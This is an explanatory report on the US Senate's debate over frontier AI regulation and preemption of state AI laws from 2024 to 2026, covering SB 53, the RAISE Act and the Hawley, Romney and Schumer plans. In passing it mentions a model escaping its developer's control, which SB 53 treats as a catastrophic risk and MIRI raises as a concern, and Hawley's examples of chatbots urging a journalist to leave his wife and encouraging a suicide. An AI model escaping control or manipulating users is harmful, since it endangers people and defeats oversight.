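# The US Senate debate over frontier AI regulation and federal preemption, from 2024: Hawley, Cruz, Warren and the bills that stalled

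## Preemption and how a bill passes the Senate

Since 2024 the Senate has debated whether the federal government should regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and whether a federal AI law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither kind of law, although senators had drafted several versions of each.

The debate in 2024 was mostly about federal oversight: which agency should examine powerful models, at what point, and with what power to stop a release. Preemption received less attention. A bipartisan House task force described it as a tool Congress could use but warned of "complex legal and policy issues", in a passage the National Law Review quotes. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Preemption has nevertheless been the central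 dispute ever since. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that the once abstract question of who should govern AI had become a practical one.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish express from implied preemption. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute what states may not do. In implied preemption, the statute has no such clause, or the clause does not cover the state law in question, but a court infers from the statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace that law.

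Implied preemption comes in two kinds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. Courts have found such fields in nuclear safety, alien registration and locomotive equipment. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws at once, or where the state law gets in the way of Congress's goals. Under Supreme Court rulings, a company can win on the first ground even if it could have asked a federal agency for permission to comply with the state law, or could have stopped selling the product.

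Most of the Senate fight has concerned express preemption clauses, because senators can draft them and count votes on them. But a bill that doesn't mention the states can still preempt their laws, and Adkins and colleagues point out that even an express clause does not stop a court from finding preemption beyond its terms. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, argues that federal agencies could then occupy the whole field of AI regulation and displace state law by implication. That seems a stretch, because courts have found this kind of preemption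 in fields full of binding federal rules, and voluntary practices are a weak substitute.

Drafters who want to protect state law add a savings clause. Some savings clauses exempt whole categories of state law from preemption, some stop a company from using its compliance with federal law as a defence, and others preserve remedies such as damages suits. Duke University (2022) warns in a short guide that the effect depends greatly on the exact words. Senators who want narrow preemption need to write it into the text, because courts may not read a broad clause narrowly. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but it has applied the presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have held that it no longer applies to express preemption clauses.

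The arguments on each side are much older than AI. Supporters of broad preemption want uniform rules for businesses that operate nationally, and they trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value experimentation by the states and think state governments answer more directly to voters. They also see damages suits in state courts as a way to fill gaps left by federal regulators. In the AI debate, advocates of uniformity complained about a "patchwork" of fifty regimes, and some estimated what it would cost. S&P Global (2025) reported an estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, through cheaper procurement and higher tax revenue from an AI productivity boom. The estimate comes from a trade association and relies on the disputed assumption that state laws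 would considerably hold back that boom.

### The state laws at stake

Four state measures come up repeatedly in the Senate debate, and only three of them deal with frontier models.

The first is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train and required their developers to set up governance programs in advance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a group of experts to work out an alternative, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025).

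Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model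 commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. It does not require a regulator to approve a model before release.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk lists the differences from SB 53: developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The act has no whistleblower protections.

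Colorado's SB 24-205, of May 2024, differed in covering AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, whatever the size of the model. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on the companies that build or use these systems and required annual impact assessments. It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, but the state's attorney general had already agreed to a pause, so the order is poor evidence of how the constitutional arguments would have fared. On May 14 Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care and the assessments but keeps duties of notice, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI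 Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it.

### SB 53 under four kinds of federal law

Express preemption can take several forms, and which one a bill uses is often unclear from the sponsor's label. A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a set period, whether or not a federal standard replaces them. Congress can also leave state laws formally untouched but withhold federal money from states that enforce them.

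Two duties in SB 53 show how much the choice matters. A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. A developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks either duty. A hypothetical federal law might require the same companies to publish a framework and report incidents to a federal office within 30 days.

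If the federal law is a floor, both of California's duties remain in force. A company that discovers an incident on the first of the month must report it to California by the 16th and to the federal office by the end of the month. To reduce this duplication, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute, and a company that opts in satisfies California by complying with the federal rule. But the substitute must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's own rule. A 72-hour federal deadline would presumably meet that standard, but a 30-day deadline would not. The provision covers only incident reports, so the framework duty would remain. A company that chose the federal route and missed the federal deadline would also be in breach of California law.

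If the federal law sets a ceiling, its 30-day deadline replaces California's 15-day one. The wording of the preemption clause determines which other state rules survive. A common formula forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and courts have generally read it to allow state duties that match the federal ones. California could then probably keep its own 30-day rule and fine companies that broke it. A clause against any state law "related to" the safety of frontier models would block that rule too. If the federal law dealt with frontier safety and required incident reports but not frameworks, a broad clause could eliminate California's framework duty without replacing it. Much of the dispute over preemption is therefore about what the federal standard would contain. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and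 that if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force.

A moratorium works more bluntly. According to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, the version that a House committee passed in May 2025 would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. SB 53 was still a pending bill then. If such a ban had been in force when California enacted it, the law would have stayed on the books, but the attorney general could not have collected penalties for a missing framework or an unreported incident, and no federal duty would have replaced the state one. Companies might have kept publishing frameworks, since the largest already did so voluntarily, but they could also have stopped. A court might well have let the whistleblower section stand, because it governs employment as much as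 it governs AI.

With a condition on federal funds, both duties remain in force when the federal law passes, and California chooses between enforcing them and taking the money. The Senate's 2025 text used this method, tying a ten-year pause to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the Senate bill used the term "temporary pause" where the House had an outright ban. The pressure on a state depends on how much it needs the money, so a rich state with large AI companies can hold out more easily than a poor rural one, and the states with frontier laws are rich. The Constitution also requires Congress to state its conditions clearly and relate them to the purpose of the funds, and forbids it to threaten a loss so large that the state has no real choice.

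### Routes through the Senate

A new bill normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Most bills never get a markup. If the committee approves a bill, it then needs time on the floor, and the majority leader controls that schedule. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader in the next Congress, has promised to move bipartisan AI safety bills through the Senate.

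On the Senate floor, senators can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. This tactic is called the filibuster, and today it seldom involves long speeches. In 2025 and 2026, Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and allied independents held 47. A preemption bill with every Republican behind it therefore still needed seven votes from the Democratic side, plus one more for each Republican who opposed it. A Democratic plan for a new AI regulator needed 13 Republicans. In 2024, the Democratic side held 51 seats and needed nine Republicans to pass any contested bill.

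A budget reconciliation bill, which carries out the Senate's budget plan, can pass without 60 votes because the Senate limits debate on it and needs only a simple majority to pass it. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator may object to a provision that changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. If the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, agrees with the objection, the provision normally drops out unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws has no obvious effect on the budget, so the Senate's drafters tied the House moratorium to broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed it into the bill, as CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* notes.

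Under the Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill can set rules about which states receive federal money, but it can hardly require AI companies to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, because such a requirement barely affects the federal budget. The simple-majority route was therefore more or less open to a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal standard behind it, while a federal floor or ceiling needed 60 votes. However, senators may offer almost unlimited amendments to a reconciliation bill before the final vote, and a simple majority can strike a provision. The moratorium got past the parliamentarian, and the Senate then removed it through one of those amendments.

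A bill can pass the Senate by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if a senator asks for its passage and nobody objects. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed this way in February 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, showed it in August 2026 as the only one that had become law. Bills against a narrow and obvious harm can pass by unanimous consent, but frontier AI bills have a much harder time, because a single objection is enough to block them and almost any version gives somebody a reason to object.

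Senators who have neither 60 votes nor unanimous consent for a measure often try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The act needs 60 votes like any other bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against military pay. Members can add unrelated measures in committee, on the floor or in the final negotiations between House and Senate, though the leaders of the armed services committees tend to drop any that threaten the bill's passage. In November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering using the bill to pass preemption, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a 2025 report from the Center for American Progress.

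All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Bills that have not passed both chambers by its end lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them under a new number and possibly a new committee chair. A new Congress began in January 2025, when Republicans took over the Senate. The next begins on January 3, 2027, when Democrats gain control of both chambers, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

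### Cruz, Hawley and Warren

Three senators recur throughout the story, and their committee posts explain a good part of what each could do.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the senior minority member of the Commerce Committee in 2024, when Cantwell chaired it. He could contest AI bills there but not schedule them. He became chair in January 2025 and could then decide which of the committee's many AI bills got a markup. Cruz has used the post to argue against a patchwork of state laws. Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* observes that this is somewhat awkward because his own state enacted a broad AI law in June 2025.

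In 2024, Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, where he worked closely with its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. Since 2025, Hawley has chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. As its chair, he can call hearings and question company executives, but the full committee's chair schedules its markups, and Cruz handles AI bills that go to Commerce.

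Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was in the majority on the Banking and Armed Services committees in 2024 and chaired a subcommittee of each. In 2025 she became the senior Democrat on Banking, which oversees export controls on advanced chips, but her party was in the minority and Tim Scott of South Carolina set the agenda. She could still offer amendments, write public letters to companies and agencies, and object to requests for unanimous consent. Her seat on Armed Services also gave her a vote on the defence bill before it reached the floor.

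## The 2024 plans for federal oversight of frontier AI

Senators had three main plans for frontier AI in 2024. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues wanted the Senate's committees to write AI bills from a shared list of priorities. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a new federal body to license AI developers and a right for people harmed by AI to sue. A group around Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, wanted federal control over the release of the largest models, and only to guard against weapons and cyberattacks. None of the plans contained a clause overriding state AI laws.

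| Plan | Models covered | Federal power over release | State law | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer group's roadmap, May 2024 | No fixed definition | Left to the committees | No rule on state AI laws | No comprehensive bill followed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, September 2023 | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Licence | Possible enforcement role for state attorneys general | No bill for the whole framework |
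| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Licence, in tiers | No provision | Turned into a bill in December |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Same threshold | Power to prohibit a release after review | No provision | Lapsed after two weeks |

### Schumer's forums and roadmap

Schumer thought the usual Senate hearing, where witnesses testify in public and each senator gets a few minutes to question them, would not work for AI. According to VentureBeat, he planned a series of "AI Insight Forums" at which experts would talk to one another while senators and their staff listened. The first took place behind closed doors on September 13, 2023, with Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai among the guests. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Schumer counted more than 60 senators in attendance. In *Chuck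 Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) recount that Schumer said afterwards he had asked the guests whether the government should regulate AI and that all of them had raised a hand, though this did not commit them to any particular rule.

Hawley and Warren both attacked Schumer's AI forum. Warren complained to reporters that senators had to listen without asking questions, according to Axios (2023). She also said that billionaires who wanted rules to protect their near-monopolies should have to lobby for them in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*. Hawley called the guests "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", a line quoted in the headline of Confino's (2023) *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*. He spent the day talking to reporters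 outside the room and told them he doubted that a law would pass, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation*. Schumer replied that he wanted an unvarnished conversation and that some later forums would be open. The critics had a point, because the companies in the room were the ones any law would bind, and no senator could question them on the record.

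Eight more forums followed that autumn. On May 15, 2024, Schumer, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Todd Young of Indiana published the results (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). Their 31-page report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024), drew on discussions with more than 150 experts.

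The four senators wanted to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, a target that IAPP traces to an earlier advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The money would go to the Energy and Commerce departments, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the federal standards institute, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). The senators also backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers shared access to computing power and data.

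The roadmap contained no bill and mostly referred questions of regulation to the committees. It asked them to consider online protections for children, testing rules for self-driving cars and a possible ban on AI for social scoring, The Washington Times (2024) reported. It also asked them to work out when the government should require an evaluation of a model before release, the central question in frontier regulation. The roadmap called for a federal privacy law, and Congress had argued for years over whether such a law should preempt the states, but it proposed no rule on state AI laws.

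This approach had some logic. The working group aimed to complement the committees because AI does not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024). Its two Democrats and two Republicans could also agree on research money far more easily than on who may block a product. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, warned that leaving the policy to committees could delay legislation until it was too late to help. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), correctly judged a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress. The Commerce Committee worked on a set of narrower AI bills that summer, but no committee had sent Schumer a comprehensive bill by the time he lost control of the floor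 schedule in January 2025.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

Hawley and Blumenthal had announced their own plan on September 8, 2023, five days before the first forum. The one-page outline, titled "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", was far more demanding than anything in Schumer's roadmap.

A company would have to register with an independent oversight body if it developed a sophisticated general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, or a model for a high-risk use, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, it would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to keep the industry from capturing the regulator by hiring its officials or placing its own people there.

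Besides oversight by the regulator, the two senators wanted people harmed by an AI system to be able to sue the company directly, for instance over privacy breaches or civil rights violations. Congress would make clear that AI is not protected by Section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields online services from most lawsuits over content that other people post. The framework also called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and countries that grossly violate human rights. Developers would have to disclose basic facts about their training data and their models' safety, and a public database would record serious incidents.

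The outline set no threshold for computing power and did not define "sophisticated". CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would have to settle such definitions before licensing could begin. A rule that started at GPT-4's level would cover a handful of companies, while one that covered every facial recognition model would reach hundreds of small vendors and have little to do with frontier AI.

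On state law, the senators suggested only that state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the federal rules. That doesn't settle whether states could set stricter rules of their own, because Congress can let state attorneys general enforce a federal standard and still override state laws that differ from it. The federal law on children's online privacy works roughly that way.

The Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on September 12, 2023. Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. He and Hawley did not introduce a bill covering the whole framework in that Congress. In September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models.

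### The clash over Section 230

Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced one piece of the framework in June 2023 as S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, whose official title begins *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023). Under the bill, Section 230 would no longer limit any civil claim or criminal charge "under Federal or State law" against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The bill kept the clause that protects services when they remove objectionable material in good faith.

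Section 230 preempts state law claims that are inconsistent with it, including most suits against platforms over what users post. Hawley's bill would have removed this protection for generative AI and let state courts apply their own rules on negligence or defamation. The moratorium that senators debated in 2025, by contrast, would have restricted state regulation of AI.

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. The transcript is in the Congressional Record (2023), under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, the bill then before the Senate. Hawley cited a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife and another whose user had killed himself after it encouraged him to. He compared AI companies with Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in baby powder once people sued. His bill would let parents go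 to court but contained no regulation or new standards.

Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. The bill belonged to the Commerce Committee, where he was the senior Republican, and his first objection was that the committee had held no hearing or markup on it. He also opposed the bill's substance because he did not want to endanger America's lead in AI investment. Investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, by his figures over 14 times the investment in Chinese ones. He said some senators wanted the government to regulate AI with "a very heavy hand".

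Hawley then reminded Cruz that he had said in a Judiciary hearing that the best way to deal with big technology companies might be to open the courtroom doors and stop trying to micromanage them. Hawley asked why AI should be any different. Cruz said he was still open to liability, but in a "focused, targeted way", and that it would be imprudent to let trial lawyers loose on every AI company. The two men agreed that Section 230 was too broad and that technology companies were harming children, but disagreed about whether AI was important enough to the economy and to competition with China to deserve gentler treatment than social media.

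TechFreedom also opposed the bill and had organised a joint letter against it. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed, pointed out that the bill removed Section 230 protection from services but not from users, so someone who used an AI tool to produce a defamatory post might stay immune while the maker of the tool did not.

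Techdirt, in *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, disputed Hawley's premise. Section 230 protects any company, large or small, that passes on other people's speech, but leaves it liable for what it creates itself. A chatbot's words are arguably the company's own, which seriously weakens Hawley's chatbot examples. Hawley told the Senate that every company he had asked at a hearing had said Section 230 did not cover its AI. If the companies were right, the families he described could already sue, and the bill would only have spared them from arguing the point in court. The bill would have had a larger effect on services that host other people's posts and also offer an AI tool. If a user wrote a libel with a social network's writing assistant, the network could have lost its immunity even though the lie was the user's idea.

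Cruz's procedural complaint was therefore stronger than it may have sounded, because senators fix this kind of drafting problem in a markup. But the committee never marked up the bill. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* still lists the June 2023 referral as the last action, and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended.

### The hearing of September 17, 2024

A year after publishing their framework, Blumenthal and Hawley called four people who had worked inside AI companies to testify before their subcommittee.

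Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until the failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. She told the senators that the leading companies were seriously trying to build AI as capable as humans and that outsiders tended to dismiss this as hype. She asked for transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, research into measuring what models can do, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and clearer rules on liability. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thought such AI might arrive in as little as three years. He said that for long periods weak security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He wanted independent testing and a safe way for employees to report concerns to the government.

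Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, argued mainly that developers should analyse and document what goes into their systems and how well those systems work in foreseeable uses. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, said that voluntary self-regulation was a myth and urged the senators to turn their own framework into law.

Harris was thus the witness closest to the sponsors' position. Toner and Saunders mainly wanted the companies to disclose more information, and a law could meet most of their requests without requiring a licence. A year later, California's SB 53 met two of Toner's requests this way, by requiring companies to publish their safety practices and by protecting whistleblowers.

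### The Romney group's plan

Romney made his proposal in an April 2024 letter to Schumer's Senate working group, together with Rhode Island Democrat Jack Reed, Kansas Republican Jerry Moran and Maine independent Angus King. The proposal dealt with four "extreme risks": that a model would help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators accepted that AI might also spread disinformation or put people out of work, but left those problems to other bills.

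The framework covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Reed's office described such models as "still yet to be developed" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that GPT-4's training had used about a fifth as many operations as the threshold.

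Under the plan, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing hardware would have to report large purchases and check their customers' identities, especially those of foreign customers. Developers would have to notify the government before they began training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would also need a licence before release, and the regulator could consider only the four risks in deciding whether to grant it. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier model might be licensed only for release to vetted customers.

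The senators listed four possible regulators without choosing one. A new interagency body could resemble the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, through which several departments jointly review foreign takeovers. The Commerce Department already had the standards institute and the office that runs export controls. The Energy Department had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. A new agency would be designed for the task but would have to be built from scratch.

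Romney, Reed, Moran and King asked for comments on their framework by May 17, two days after Schumer's working group published its roadmap, so the group can hardly have learned much from the replies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that the plan covered misuse but missed the risk that developers lose control of the AI. It wrote that such a loss of control could be catastrophic even if everyone using the system meant well.

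#### From framework to bill

The group, now joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced its bill on December 19, 2024. S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under an official confirmed by the Senate. Eight other agencies and offices, from the Energy Department to the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee. This design combined the first two options in the April letter.

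The sponsors kept the threshold and added radiological weapons to the list of risks. They did not add loss of control, and they barred the office from requiring tests for any risk outside the list. They also dropped the duty to notify the government before training. Instead, owners of very large data centers would have to report the facilities' locations. The bill set the threshold for reporting at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed.

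The biggest change was to the licence. A developer would test its model with an evaluation designed by the office, comparing what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do without any frontier model. The developer would then notify the office and send it the results. The office could begin a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

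The bill would have let a developer release a model unless the government said no, whereas a licence requires approval first. Its text had two gaps that a committee could easily have fixed. It did not explicitly require the developer to wait for the review to end, although it let the Commerce Secretary set timelines by regulation. Its definition also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", which, read literally, could exclude unreleased models, the kind the office was supposed to review.

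The bill has neither a preemption clause nor a savings clause, so courts would have had to decide whether it preempted state laws. Nothing in it would have stopped a company from also obeying a state law like SB 53. But a company could have argued for field preemption, and its case would have been stronger than usual because the bill imposed binding federal rules on weapons risks.

The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after its introduction. The Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and the bill's lead sponsor, Mitt Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy had welcomed it as the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI. Its sponsors probably meant it as a proposal for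 the next Congress, since they could hardly have expected such an ambitious bill to pass in the two weeks that remained.

### Would licensing have worked?

The best argument for controlling release in advance is that some harms can't be undone. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a lawsuit comes too late, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, either. The government also knows things about weapons that companies don't, and may not be allowed to tell them, so a company can't fully judge whether its model's answers about nuclear design are dangerous.

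These are good reasons for a government review before release, but they don't quite show that a licence is needed. The power to prohibit in Romney's bill would also let the government step in before any harm. If the regulator is slow or short of staff, a licensing system holds up safe models, while a review system lets dangerous ones through. The bill would have authorised $50 million for Romney's office, so understaffing was a practical concern.

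The objection that worries me-too regulators least and engineers most is about measurement.

A regulator that refuses a licence has to defend the decision with its own science, which it wouldn't need if it only repeated a company's test results. In 2024 nobody had a reliable way to measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. The Romney group conceded in its letter that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online. Its bill gave the office one year to design an evaluation and a baseline. With a poor test, the office would have blocked harmless models or given dangerous ones federal approval. Disclosure laws rely on the same immature tests, but errors do less damage because the results don't determine whether a model can be released.

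The Romney bill could also have caused delays. After a prohibition, a developer could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each step, including the first review, could take 90 days, so a developer could wait about nine months for a final answer, which is a long time in this industry. These delays are relevant to Cruz's worry about China, though the bill would have applied equally to Chinese models offered to Americans. It would have been harder to enforce against a foreign developer that posted a model online for anyone to download.

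In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, the R Street Institute called the Hawley–Blumenthal approach heavy-handed and argued that existing agencies could already regulate AI. This argument is persuasive for facial recognition or hiring software, where privacy and discrimination laws apply regardless of the technology, but weaker for frontier models, because no agency had clear authority to stop the release of one.

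Critics also say that licensing protects incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams that newcomers can't. Altman gave this suspicion some support in May 2023, when he told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. His testimony proves little by itself, because a company might favor licensing to keep out rivals or because it believes its product is dangerous.

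The charge is fairly strong against the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, because a small firm with a high-risk product would also have needed a licence. It seems much weaker against the Romney threshold. In 2024, the computing needed to train a model with 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, and testing would have cost little by comparison. But as computing got cheaper, smaller companies would have crossed the threshold, and the Commerce Secretary could only have recommended that Congress change it.

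A less obvious problem for newcomers was the Romney bill's definition of a developer, which included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model (adapts it with further training). A startup that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model for hospitals, for example, could have had to meet the same testing and security standards as the company that built the model. The power to prohibit open releases would also have hurt such firms, which depend on downloadable models. The sponsors wrote that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", but only in a "sense of Congress" section, which has no legal force. An exemption for small firms that make minor changes would have protected newcomers better.

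Hawley's framework addressed the risk of regulatory capture by giving people the right to sue. Companies can win over a regulator more easily than every jury, and liability costs a newcomer nothing until someone has been harmed. Licensing and the right to sue therefore worked better together than licensing would have alone. Cruz had already rejected the lawsuits, and he was even more opposed to a new regulator.

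## Cruz and the AI Safety Institute bill of 2024

Cruz also fought the Future of AI Innovation Act, a much milder bill that would have given the AI Safety Institute (AISI) a permanent legal basis. AISI was a small federal office that tested AI models with their developers' consent and had no power to license or block them. The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, which took it further than any of the licensing proposals. It died in December, when Cruz and a few other Republicans kept it out of the year-end legislation.

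### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department set up the institute in 2023 (Inside Global Tech, 2024). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and mostly leaves regulation to other agencies. The institute's staff were to evaluate models, study how to measure AI safety, and write guidelines on reducing risks and detecting AI-generated content, according to MeriTalk. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release, though no law required it.

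No law had created the AI Safety Institute. Its work came largely from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which a new president could cancel at once. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to do so. Cancelling the order would not by itself have closed the institute, but a new commerce secretary could have closed it without a vote in Congress. The institute was also short of money. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* puts its funding at $10 million, which Congress had provided in March 2024.

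### What the bill would have changed

Cantwell introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) on April 18, 2024. The original cosponsors were Young, John Hickenlooper (a Colorado Democrat) and Marsha Blackburn (a Tennessee Republican). The April text would have required the Commerce Department to establish the institute within a year, so a later administration would have needed Congress to abolish it. It would also have raised the number of technical experts NIST could hire under a special hiring authority from 15 to 30.

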